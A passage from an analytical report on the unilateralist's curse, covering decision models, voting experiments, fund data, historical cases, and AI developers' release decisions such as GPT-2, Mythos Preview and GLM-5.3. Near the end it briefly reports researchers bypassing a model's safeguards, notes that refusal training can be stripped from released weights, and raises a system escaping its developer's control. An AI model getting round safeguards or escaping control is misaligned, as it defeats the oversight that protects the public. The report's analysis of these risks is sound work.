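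With these thresholds, the five scientists would have avoided both mistakes. E's estimate of +0.3 for the harmful finding is well below 1.13, so the finding would stay secret. A's estimate of −0.2 for the useful result is well above −1.13, so A would not veto the paper.

### When actors can only tell good from bad

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* uses a simpler model in which each actor receives one of two signals, "good" or "bad". The mathematics comes from *Convicting the Innocent*, a 1998 paper on juries by the political economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer. Suppose there are 15 actors, good and bad actions are equally common, each signal is right 75 percent of the time, and taking a bad action does as much harm as failing to take a good one.

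If everyone follows their own signal, the choice of an actor with a favourable signal decides the outcome only when the other fourteen signals are all unfavourable. The favourable signal cancels one of those, and each of the remaining thirteen triples the odds that the action is bad. Those odds are then 3¹³ to 1, or about 1.6 million to 1. Anyone who works this out will not act, so following one's own signal is not an equilibrium.

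Always keeping quiet isn't an equilibrium either. If the others would stay silent whatever they thought, their silence would reveal nothing, so an actor with a favourable signal would have a 75 percent chance of being right and should go ahead.

The post finds an equilibrium in which actors with unfavourable signals never act and those with favourable signals act with some probability a. They must be equally happy to act or not, since otherwise they wouldn't leave it to chance. This requires

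3 × [(1 − 0.75a) / (1 − 0.25a)]¹⁴ = 1

The 3 is the evidence from the actor's own signal. The fraction compares how likely another actor is to stay silent when the action is good and when it is bad, and it applies to each of the fourteen other actors. The solution is a = 0.145, so an actor with a favourable signal should go ahead about one time in seven.

| Who decides (15 actors, 75% accuracy) | Bad action happens | Good action missed | Average error |
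|---|---|---|---|
| Any one, all naive | 98.7% | almost never | 49% |
| Any one, in equilibrium | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One actor chosen in advance | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rational actors avoid the near-certain disaster, but they still do worse than one of them would alone. Adding actors doesn't help, and as the group grows without limit, the chance that a bad action happens approaches 42 percent and the chance of missing a good one approaches 19 percent. The post calls rational unilateralists "still rather lousy" and recommends voting.

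The equilibrium is also fragile. Armstrong's 2012 report proves that when the best common strategy involves chance, any single actor can change its own probability of acting without affecting the expected result. One of the fifteen could therefore act on every favourable signal and do no harm on average. If all fifteen did so, the result would again be the one in the top row.

### Why finer judgements work better

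Careful actors did well with bell-curve estimates and badly with yes-or-no signals, although they couldn't communicate in either case. An actor with an estimate can require stronger evidence before acting. Favourable yes-or-no signals are all equally strong, so an actor can act less often only by deciding at random whether to act on one.

Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, replaced the two signals of the jury game with a continuous range, from strong signs of innocence to strong signs of guilt. In their equilibrium, jurors no longer randomise, and each votes to convict if the evidence of guilt is above a cutoff, much as Bostrom and colleagues' actors go ahead only above a threshold.

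Suppose V is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, σ = 1, and there are again 15 actors under the any-one rule. An actor deciding alone would be wrong 16 percent of the time. If each actor knows only whether its own estimate is positive or negative, the group is wrong 22 percent of the time in equilibrium. If each knows the estimate itself and acts only when it is above about 1.76, the group is wrong 3 percent of the time.

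Yes-or-no signals limit how well a group can do. If signals are right 75 percent of the time, a favourable one is three times as common with good actions as with bad ones, so no actor can be more than three times as likely to take a good action as a bad one. If the actors make bad actions very rare, they will miss most of the good ones too. Estimates with bell-curve errors impose no such limit, because a higher estimate is stronger evidence that the action is good.

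Duggan and Martinelli's 1998 draft concluded that a jury that needs unanimity keeps making mistakes however large it is. According to a summary in a mathematics database, the published version, *A Bayesian model of voting in juries* (2002), restricts this result to cases where the strength of any one signal is bounded. *Convergence results for unanimous voting*, according to its summary in the same database, describes a condition, equivalent to a known one for auctions, under which unanimous decisions become correct as the group grows.

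The good results for thresholds therefore depend on the shape of the errors. With the heavy-tailed errors that resembled Bailey's data, and V again either +1 or −1, no single estimate can shift the odds by more than a factor of about 7. An estimate of +10 is then hardly any evidence that the action is good, because it almost certainly results from a large error. Acting only on an extremely favourable estimate would mean acting on such an error.

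### Approving against one's own judgement

When the yes-or-no game requires everyone to agree, the adjustment is reversed, and each of fifteen veto-holders with an unfavourable signal approves anyway about 85 percent of the time. The group then blocks 43 percent of good actions, compared with 98.7 percent if everyone is naive, but lets through 18 percent of bad ones.

The jury version of this result is surprising because people usually defend unanimity as a protection for the innocent. Fifteen strategic jurors would convict an innocent defendant 18 percent of the time if they all had to agree, but less than 2 percent of the time under majority vote. Jurors can avoid the problem by talking. Duggan and Martinelli note that when signals are yes or no and jurors want the same thing, one straw vote lets them share everything they know.

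A different ballot can help even if the voters don't talk to each other. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, argue that the failure occurs because people voting under unanimity can express doubt only by blocking the proposal. Someone with a weak objection doesn't want to block it alone, so the objection never counts. They propose letting each member vote yes, no or veto. A proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes.

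When favourable and unfavourable signals are about equally reliable, members who share a goal vote honestly under this rule and do not use the veto. In the example with fifteen actors, the average error falls from 30 percent to 1.7 percent, the same as under majority vote. Members use the veto when an unfavourable signal is so reliable that it outweighs favourable signals from everyone else. The engineer who noticed that the laboratory's ventilation could let a virus escape would have such a signal.

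Bouton and colleagues prove that their rule does at least as well as both majority rule and unanimity, whatever the size of the group and the quality of its information. They measure success by how often the group decides correctly, which means adopting a reform if it makes no member worse off and rejecting it otherwise. By that standard, a member is right to block a reform that would hurt only that member, so the rule offers no remedy for vetoes that serve a private interest at everyone else's expense.

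Members might also keep using the veto as they did before the change. If they expect nobody else to cast an ordinary no, they have no reason to cast one, because a single ordinary no can't affect the result. Bouton and colleagues think this is unlikely to last, because even a few ordinary no votes would give others a reason to cast them. The European Union has tried something similar. Since the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam, a government can abstain from a foreign-policy decision without blocking it, unless more than a third of member states abstain.

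### What an actor would have to know

To find the right threshold, an actor needs to know how many actors there are, how noisy their estimates are, how true values are distributed and what strategy the others are using. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that this is demanding, and that people have limited powers of calculation and rarely judge an action's value as a single number.

A wrong guess about N can greatly reduce the expected value of the outcome. Suppose that μ = 0 and σ = τ = 1, and that there are twenty actors who each believe there is only one other. They use the threshold of 0.54 and get an expected value of 0.179, twice what naive actors would get but only half of the 0.354 they could have had. If there are two actors and each believes there are twenty, their threshold of 1.84 makes them so cautious that they get 0.187, less than the 0.282 they would have got by being naive.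 Someone who doesn't know how many laboratories can make a certain virus can't tell which of these mistakes is more likely.

If four of the five scientists are naive, the fifth should act only on an estimate above about 3, which almost never occurs. The group's payoff then rises from 0.211 to about 0.233, which is what four naive actors would get without the fifth. One careful actor can do little more than withdraw, because under the any-one rule no actor can stop the others from acting.

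The thresholds above would also be too strict if the actors shared some of their errors, because the others' refusals would then be weaker evidence against the action. Experiments are needed to find out how people behave in such situations.

### The principle of conformity

Because the calculation is so demanding, Bostrom and colleagues propose a broader rule, the *principle of conformity*. People who want to serve the common good and can act or block alone should use that power less often, to the point where the group as a whole is no longer biased. Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. People can share their evidence, correct their estimates as described above, or defer to the group about what to do while keeping their own opinion ("comply in action, defy in thought").

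The simplest form of deference is the norm that only the tallest person decides. That person doesn't need to know how many others there are or how noisy their estimates are, but everyone has to know whether somebody taller could act. Bostrom and colleagues don't expect such a norm to catch on. It also ignores what everyone else knows and offers no protection if the tallest person's judgement is poor.

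Letting the tallest actor decide alone may be better or worse than a shared threshold, depending on how finely people can judge. With five actors, bell-curve errors and μ = 0, the tallest alone earns 0.282, compared with 0.332 under the best shared threshold. In the game with fifteen yes-or-no signals, the tallest is wrong 25 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent under the equilibrium strategy. Armstrong noted in a 2012 report that a group might do better by giving its members different roles.

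Under the norm, the tallest person does not need to condition on being decisive. They still need to know μ and shrink their estimate towards it, because even a lone naive actor does net harm when μ is far enough below zero.

Other norms use more of the group's knowledge. People can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they can't communicate, imagine how a vote would go and act on the result. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Existing laws are less useful across borders, because the country with the most favourable view of an action is the one most likely to allow it.

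A vote also raises the question of who should take part. If only those able to act can vote, the result may favour action, since people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means to act. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a plan to cool the earth, where one nation intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting that nation vote seems unfair to the four that have agreed to be bound, and excluding it may encourage others to accept the result.

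Critics of the principle point to people who were right to defy their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought this wrong. If he had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, the papers would have stayed secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have favoured the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points to Galileo as another awkward case. Bostrom and colleagues admitted in their 2013 draft that the principle could imply that he should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the earth goes round the sun, but they left this out of the published version.

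Such cases are a stronger argument against letting one person decide for the group than against having everyone ask for stronger evidence before acting. Suppose that μ is +0.5, so that people who act alone usually do good. Letting only the tallest of five naive actors decide lowers the payoff slightly, from 0.588 to 0.584. If all five instead use the best common threshold, about 0.93 in this case, the payoff rises to 0.643. But this calculation assumes that the actors aren't already too timid. If fear of the authorities has raised their threshold well above 0.93, more caution would make things worse.

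### When to worry about the curse

In a 2016 reply, Armstrong accepts the argument for conformity but doubts that people need to apply it everywhere, because institutions often apply it for them. One example is a researcher whose computer search finds a molecule that might treat malaria but could have side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass it on, since later stages of drug development exist largely to find such problems. In this report's terms, passing the molecule on doesn't decide the outcome, because every later stage can veto it, and an early reviewer who rejected every doubtful molecule would be an over-cautious veto-holder.

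Armstrong makes a similar point about entrepreneurs. A founder may be wrong to expect success when most people expect the business to fail, but a market economy benefits from many people trying. Like the venture capital comparison, this one is a poor guide to actions whose losses fall mainly on other people.

The reply names three areas where the curse needs attention: small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Armstrong's example of poor regulation is leaded petrol, which came into use in the 1920s, when governments had little ability to control pollution. Its designer should have taken more care because nobody else could catch the mistake. Armstrong says large technology companies have a similar responsibility when they can release a product to so many people at once that governments may find it too popular to ban. He puts future artificial intelligence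 in all three categories.

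## What experiments, fund data and history show

Well-meaning actors can avoid most of the unilateralist's curse if they require stronger evidence before acting alone, and even stronger evidence when more people could act. Experiments suggest that people are more careful when their choice binds a group but take little notice of its size.

### Choosing a box for everyone

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. In some experiments, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to scenarios. In others, laypeople played games for money. The people who could impose an event on everyone always shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it. In a real case of this kind, one team synthesised the horsepox genome and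 published it, even though other researchers might have held back for fear of misuse.

*Unilateralist* (Baldava, 2025) is a computer simulation of one of the games, in which a reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player privately gets a hint that points to one box, along with the percentage chance, from 51 to 100, that the hint is right. The group opens box A unless at least one player chooses to impose box B on everyone.

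A player deciding alone should follow any hint, but one in a group has to allow for the others' silence, which is evidence for A. If hints of every strength are equally common, the best common threshold t (as a fraction, not a percentage) satisfies

t/(1 − t) × [t/(2 − t)]^(N−1) = 1

The first factor is the odds in favour of B given a hint exactly at the threshold. The fraction in square brackets compares how likely another player is to stay silent when the reward is in B with how likely that is when the reward is in A. For two players, t is two-thirds, so each should impose B only if the hint is at least 67 percent reliable.

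Baldava fitted simple formulas to Lewis and colleagues' data on the thresholds people chose. The table compares the averages from those formulas with the equation's solution.

| Players | Average chosen threshold, reward of $0.01 | Average chosen threshold, reward of $1 | Best common threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 80% | 74% |
| 10 | 76% | 80% | 89% |
| 40 | 77% | 81% | 96% |

The formulas smooth the data, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure. The players were more cautious than a naive player, who would impose B on any hint above 50 percent. With three players, the average threshold is about right, and for a dollar it is slightly too cautious. But it rises by only one percentage point between three players and forty, when it should rise by 22. If the reward is in A and forty players all use a threshold of 77 percent, at least one of them will impose B 89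 percent of the time. With the best threshold, that would happen 6 percent of the time.

Differences between people make the problem worse. In Baldava's simulation, players' thresholds have a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points, so some players need much less convincing than others, and the least cautious have the most influence on the result. With three players and a penny at stake, the group opens the wrong box about 21 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent if everyone used the best threshold.

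Lewis and colleagues attribute their results to two opposing tendencies. People often impose an event that looks only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. They also dislike being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes decline to impose an event that looks good. The first tendency is usually stronger, so people impose too often, but the dislike of sole responsibility reduces the excess when few people can impose the event and they know the stakes are high.

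This fear is an unreliable substitute for the calculation, because it seems to help least when many people can act, which is when the curse is worst. The experiments are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size, since the professionals were responding to scenarios and the players of the box game could win at most a dollar.

### People vote differently when one vote is enough

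The venture-capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson (DFJ) found that its partners were turning down companies that later succeeded, because too few partners voted yes. It therefore let a single yes vote trigger an investment. Piezunka and Schilke report in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* that the partners then became much less willing to vote yes, and the new rule did not have the effect the firm wanted.

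Piezunka and Schilke tested this reaction in ten experiments with more than 3,400 people, mostly working professionals at online seminars. Each participant played a partner in a venture-capital firm, read short profiles of nine start-ups and voted on each. The profiles came from real companies, with identifying details changed. Five had failed and four had grown steadily, which the participants didn't know. In the first experiment, with MBA students, a team gained two points for investing in a success and lost one for investing in a failure. The effect sizes below are differences measured in standard deviations.

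| Participants | Rules compared | Average yes votes out of nine | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 MBA students | One yes is enough / two are needed | 2.86 / 3.89 | 0.82 |
| 410 seminar participants | One yes is enough / three are needed | 3.49 / 4.48 | 0.71 |
| 232 seminar participants | Three noes block / one no blocks | 4.66 / 5.26 | 0.39 |

In the last row, people reacted to a veto in the same way, voting against an investment less often when a single no could block it. In theory, both adjustments are in the right direction.

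Changing the rule therefore has less effect than it would if people kept voting the same way. When two votes were needed, the students voted yes 43 percent of the time. If their votes were independent and all the start-ups looked equally good, a team of five would invest in 72 percent of them. If the students voted the same way when one yes was enough, the team would invest in 94 percent. But under that rule they voted yes only 32 percent of the time, which lowers the figure to 85 percent. The change in their voting cancels about two-fifths of the rule change's effect.

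Piezunka and Schilke also calculated which investments about fifty real teams would have made. The number of investments did not differ significantly between the one-vote and two-vote rules (p = 0.09). With so few teams, the result is compatible with either partial or complete cancellation.

To find out why people changed their votes, Piezunka and Schilke asked some participants to imagine that the team had invested only because of their yes vote, and to write about what this implied about the start-up's quality. These participants voted yes 3.45 times on average, against 3.84 for a group that wrote about something else. The difference is small, but it suggests that people can reason as if their vote were decisive when prompted, and that many don't fully do so on their own.

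Talking to teammates before the vote weakened the effect of the rule, which makes sense if people learn from discussion what they would otherwise have to infer. The effect disappeared when participants believed they knew more about a start-up than their teammates did. People who think they have better information may be right to rely on it, but those who are mistaken will also see little reason to hold back.

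Group size again made no clear difference. In an experiment with 510 people, those in groups of six voted much like those in groups of three. Piezunka and Schilke suggest that the contrast may have been too small to notice, but the result fits the box game, where people hardly adjusted even to much larger groups. It is unclear whether the extra caution improved the teams' choices, because the experiments measured yes votes, not good decisions. Under the students' scoring, a team that bought all nine companies would have gained three points.

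### Experimental juries

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) found that experimental juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Theory predicts the opposite for strategic jurors. They could account for both the individual votes and the verdicts with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, most often when the two are nearly equal.

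A small example shows how voting mistakes can reverse the prediction. Suppose five jurors each have a signal that is right 75 percent of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Suppose also that one vote in ten goes the opposite way by mistake, and nobody adjusts for this.

| | Unanimity, no slips | Unanimity, with slips | Majority, no slips | Majority, with slips |
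|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent defendant convicted | 14% | 11% | 10% | 16% |

Under unanimity, one mistaken vote for acquittal is enough to prevent a conviction. Such mistakes also reduce a guilty defendant's chance of conviction from 57 to 36 percent. Similarly, in decisions about the common good, careless veto-holders would allow fewer wrong actions than perfectly strategic veto-holders, but would also block more beneficial ones.

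*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and a stricter standard of proof than earlier experiments. It found that people vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts. Real actors seem to fall between naive and fully rational.

### Wrong and missed investments in mutual funds

Data on both kinds of error are rare outside the laboratory, but *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) draws such data from the stock market. American mutual funds have to report their holdings every quarter, which shows what each fund bought, and the stocks it did not buy still have a public price. The study covers 153,457 decisions to buy by 609 funds between late 2004 and early 2007.

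Csaszar used analysts' descriptions to sort the funds by how they made decisions. In 52 funds, several managers could each buy stocks independently, which is close to the any-one rule. In 233, the managers had to agree, and 324 had a single manager. A purchase counted as wrong if the stock then did worse than the average stock the fund could have bought, and a good stock the fund passed over counted as missed. To make funds of different sizes comparable, Csaszar measured each fund's errors against those of 100,000 randomly chosen portfolios.

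The results match the predictions of Sah and Stiglitz's model. Funds whose managers could act independently missed fewer good stocks but bought more bad ones than funds whose managers had to agree. Funds with one manager were in between on both measures, though their differences from the funds that needed agreement were not statistically significant.

Independent managers also bought more, though the difference was much smaller than simple arithmetic would suggest. If two managers each like half of a hundred stocks and their opinions are unrelated, they will buy 75 when either can decide and 25 when both must agree, or three times as many. In the data, funds with independent managers bought an average of 26 stocks per quarter, and funds that needed agreement bought 16. After allowing for differences such as fund size, Csaszar puts the increase at 30 to 50 percent. The managers may have adjusted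 to their rule, as the experimental voters did, or they may have had similar opinions to begin with.

Csaszar estimates that a reduction in missed stocks of about this size would by itself raise an annual return from 10 percent to 11.3 percent. But the funds with independent managers lost this advantage by making more bad purchases, and overall returns did not depend on the rule. The bell-curve model predicts this result when μ is zero, because the two rules then lose the same amount. In this study μ is zero by construction, since Csaszar compares every stock with the average. Equal returns would also fit the view that stock prices are unpredictable.

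The effects are small compared with other influences on a fund, and the decision rule alone accounts for about half a percent of the variation in missed stocks. Also, nobody assigned the rules at random, so bolder managers may have preferred funds that let them act alone.

### Lone actors who turned out to be right

Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that the world would be better off if people had always followed the principle of conformity. In his post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, David Hornbein takes this as a reason to reject a general rule of caution. He adds Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman to the examples of Ellsberg and Galileo.

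Hornbein argues that people who act alone already face plenty of resistance, including loyalty to friends, the wish to conform, lawsuits, prison and lost promotions. On this view, a principle of conformity would slow progress further. Where special caution is needed, as with weapons technology, Hornbein thinks the dangers are widely understood and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. Hornbein therefore holds that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to the specific harm it would do.

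The examples differ in how well they fit the model, which assumes that everyone involved shares a goal. Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis and Tubman led people out of slavery, but their opponents did not share their goals. Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report an attack. His decision was more like a veto than an action. Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands before delivering babies, fits better, because the other doctors presumably also wanted their patients to live. A commenter on the post doubts even the case of the Pentagon Papers, since many of the people who kept them secret had taken part in what the papers revealed.

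Thomas Austin, the landowner who brought rabbits to Australia, is the standard example of the harm done when the most optimistic actor decides. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Like Ellsberg, he did something that many others could have done but had chosen not to do. A rule that stopped anyone from acting in such cases would have prevented the damage to Australian farmland, but it would also have kept the Pentagon Papers secret.

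Some cases are hard to judge even in hindsight. In the late 1970s, the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments knew, and published it. They thought more public scrutiny of nuclear policy was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues, writing almost forty years later, say it is perhaps too soon to tell whether this was a mistake.

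Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, perhaps because they were rarer but more spectacular, and that the curse may have helped when scholars deferred too much to authority. They add that scientists now win prizes for being original and first. If the old pressure to conform has weakened, the curse could do more harm in science today than it did in Galileo's time.

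### What famous cases can say about the prior mean

The historical record contains only actions that somebody took, and people take the actions that look good to them, so a good record doesn't show that μ is positive. With μ = −0.5 and σ = τ = 1, the actions that a single naive actor takes have an average value of +0.23, even though the average proposal is harmful.

Selective memory can distort the record further. With five naive actors and the same μ, the any-one rule loses 0.065 per proposal. If people later remember every success but only half of the failures, the remembered cases will appear to show a gain of 0.066 per proposal.

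Cases in which one person defied everybody else are more revealing, because a rule requiring more agreement would have stopped them. The model predicts that they turn out badly. When μ = 0 and σ = τ = 1, an action that exactly one of five naive actors favours has an average value of −0.64, and one that exactly one of twenty favours averages −1.43. For actions with one supporter in five to average zero, μ would have to be about 2.5, and more than 99 percent of all proposals would then be good.

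If lone dissenters really have done good on average, it is therefore more likely that one of the model's assumptions fails than that nearly everything people propose is beneficial. The majority may have wanted something else, the dissenter may have known more, or the opponents may all have made the same mistake. A comment on Hornbein's post describes a population in which 90 percent of people take their opinion from the same guru, so their huge majority amounts to a single judgement. If Galileo's critics mostly repeated the view of the Church, the count of independent judgements was closer to one against one. When μ = 0, an action on which two equally good judges disagree has an average value of zero.

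Which explanation is right matters to someone who wants to act alone today, because opposition is weak evidence against an action when the opponents share one source and strong evidence when they reached the same conclusion separately. The fame of Semmelweis's case doesn't make separately reached opposition weaker evidence.

A list of cases is least informative about rare disasters. Suppose 199 of every 200 lone actions do good worth 1 and the other does harm worth 1,000. The average value of an action is then about −4, but a historian who examined 100 of them would have a 61 percent chance of finding no disaster. Armstrong observes that society tends to be badly prepared for such events because they are rare and memories of them fade.

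Past cases may also not represent what people can do now. One reader of Hornbein's post argues that somebody else would soon have invented the machine gun if its inventor had not, whereas some future inventions could decide humanity's future. Another replies that people in every age could have said the same about their own. The historical cases can't settle this, because the disagreement is about whether future proposals will resemble past ones.

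### Actions that nobody took

Estimating μ from history requires a record of the proposals people rejected as well as those they carried out. For the rabbits, that would mean listing the other animals settlers released and those they considered releasing but didn't. Such lists rarely exist. Csaszar notes that organisations seldom record the projects they turn down, and the funds were an exception only because other investors kept trading the stocks they rejected.

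Secrets leave even less evidence. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that other physicists, like Rotblat, at first kept the danger of uranium secret. If all of them had kept quiet, historians might never have known that there was a decision to make. The record would show neither the benefits nor the harm that their silence prevented.

The gap matters less for judging whether conformity would have helped under the any-one rule, because conformity would only have stopped actions that somebody took, and many of those are on record. It matters a great deal for vetoes, because conformity would have let through actions that somebody blocked, and no one can observe how those would have turned out.

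Some institutions could at least record what they refuse. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought might help to make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was easy to misuse. A list of the papers they rejected would show how often they refused and why. It would not show what would have happened if the papers had been published, so researchers would still have to estimate the value of publishing each one, and their estimates would have the same kind of error as the editors' did.

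## AI decisions that one developer can take for everyone

An author whose paper one journal rejects can send it to another or put it online, so the publication of dangerous research follows the any-one rule. Some decisions about artificial intelligence work the same way, and others only appear to. The unilateralist's curse applies in full to a decision that passes four tests:

1. One actor's choice is enough to bring about the effect.
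2. The other actors can't undo it.
3. All the actors are judging the same action, worth the same whoever takes it.
4. All of them want the same thing.

If one actor can't take the action alone, or if others can reverse the result, the most optimistic actor doesn't decide for everyone. If the actors are judging different actions or want different things, one of them may still decide for everyone, but not necessarily because it overestimated the action's value. Here is how these tests apply to four things an AI developer might do.

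| Decision | Is one actor enough? | Is it beyond undoing? | Same action for all? | Same goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model's weights | Yes | Yes | Roughly | In part |
| Publishing a dangerous method | Yes, if readers can use it | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Training a much more capable system | Only if nobody can contain it | Disputed | Disputed | In part |
| Offering a model through a controlled service | Yes, while the service runs | Mostly not | No | In part |

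### Weights and methods

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Some developers keep them on private servers. Others post them online, so one company's decision can let anyone with enough hardware copy, run and modify the model.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who releases weights can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "once weights are out, they can't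 be pulled back".

Two developers deciding whether to release similar models are judging roughly the same action, since an attacker needs only one of the models. But the value of a release also depends on which models people can already get. Before OpenAI released the postponed model, gpt-oss, its researchers trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and compared it with other open and closed models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

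A published method is as hard to take back as published weights, and its effect is the same whoever publishes it. The harm it does depends on what its readers already have. In its model card for *GLM-5.3*, the Chinese developer Z.ai attributes all of the model's improvement to further training of the base model behind GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. If someone published a method for achieving that kind of gain in a dangerous skill, readers could apply it without building a model from scratch.

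### Training and controlled services

Training a much more capable system does not affect outsiders as long as its developer controls it and nobody steals it. One developer can decide for everyone only if the system can escape that control, or if its owner can use it to impose something on everyone else. Developers may also be judging different actions, because each may trust its own safety work more than its rivals'.

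A controlled service gives users access to a model but not to its weights, so the developer can correct both kinds of error after launch, loosening a safeguard that blocks good uses or tightening one that lets bad uses through. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Fable 5 this way in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Dianne Penn of Anthropic said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, and it expected to redirect fewer harmless requests as testing continued.

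Withdrawing access to a model doesn't undo all the effects of granting it. A user who has already built an attack with the model still has the attack. A rival can also copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Fable 5 redirects some distillation requests too. If the rival then released the copy's weights, the original developer could no longer reverse its decision to make those abilities available.

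### GPT-2 and its replication

In early 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, a language model, but released only a small version with 124 million parameters (weights) because it worried that people might use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It then released larger versions in stages. It planned to release the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, after a few more months, unless its partners' findings or misuse of the existing versions gave it a reason to stop.

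Before OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University presented their own version in *OpenGPT-2* and made its weights available. They noted that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being difficult to replicate. OpenAI had held back the weights but published the method, so outsiders still had to do the engineering and pay for the computing. When it released the full model in November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

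MIT Technology Review quotes Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, calling the experiment useful. It also reports an objection from Vanya Cohen, who helped replicate the model, that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, so OpenAI's delay of about nine months was unnecessary. The any-one rule limited the loss, as it usually does with beneficial actions, because other developers were free to release a similar model. But if the model had been dangerous, that freedom would have made OpenAI's caution ineffective.

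### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on them without human help. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, its report on testing, that it had decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities. Instead it gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as a head start for defenders. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) contrasts this response to a specific danger with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 as a general precaution because it didn't know what the effects would be.

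AISI estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, was about as good at hacking as a closed Anthropic model from February.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates the release of the weights to 28 August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By Z.ai's figures, the model was slightly better than the closed Fable 5 at finding flaws but behind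 it by a wider margin at exploiting them. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes outside tests by the security firm Irregular, in which the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, more than any earlier open model.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass Z.ai's added safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they also say GLM-5.3 can help defenders. By then the organisations in Project Glasswing had used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

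This looks like the aerosol case, with one actor going ahead after others held back. At least two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had models that were as good or better at hacking and kept the weights private. But releasing such a model in August was different from releasing one in April, because defenders had had months to find flaws. The companies' refusals are also weak evidence about whether releasing the weights would serve the common good, since both sell access to their closed models. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the decision to restrict Mythos "very much a PR play".

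It isn't clear that the release was harmful on balance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. Lambert expected more attacks, but thought existing risks would accelerate rather than reach a completely new level of danger. By the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerabilities called "Black October", Lambert largely stood by this view but was nervous about it. Podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model.

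When informed people disagree this much about one release, σ is probably large. If Lambert is roughly right, the harm is also moderate, which is the range where the any-one rule does the most damage.

### "If anyone builds it, everyone dies"

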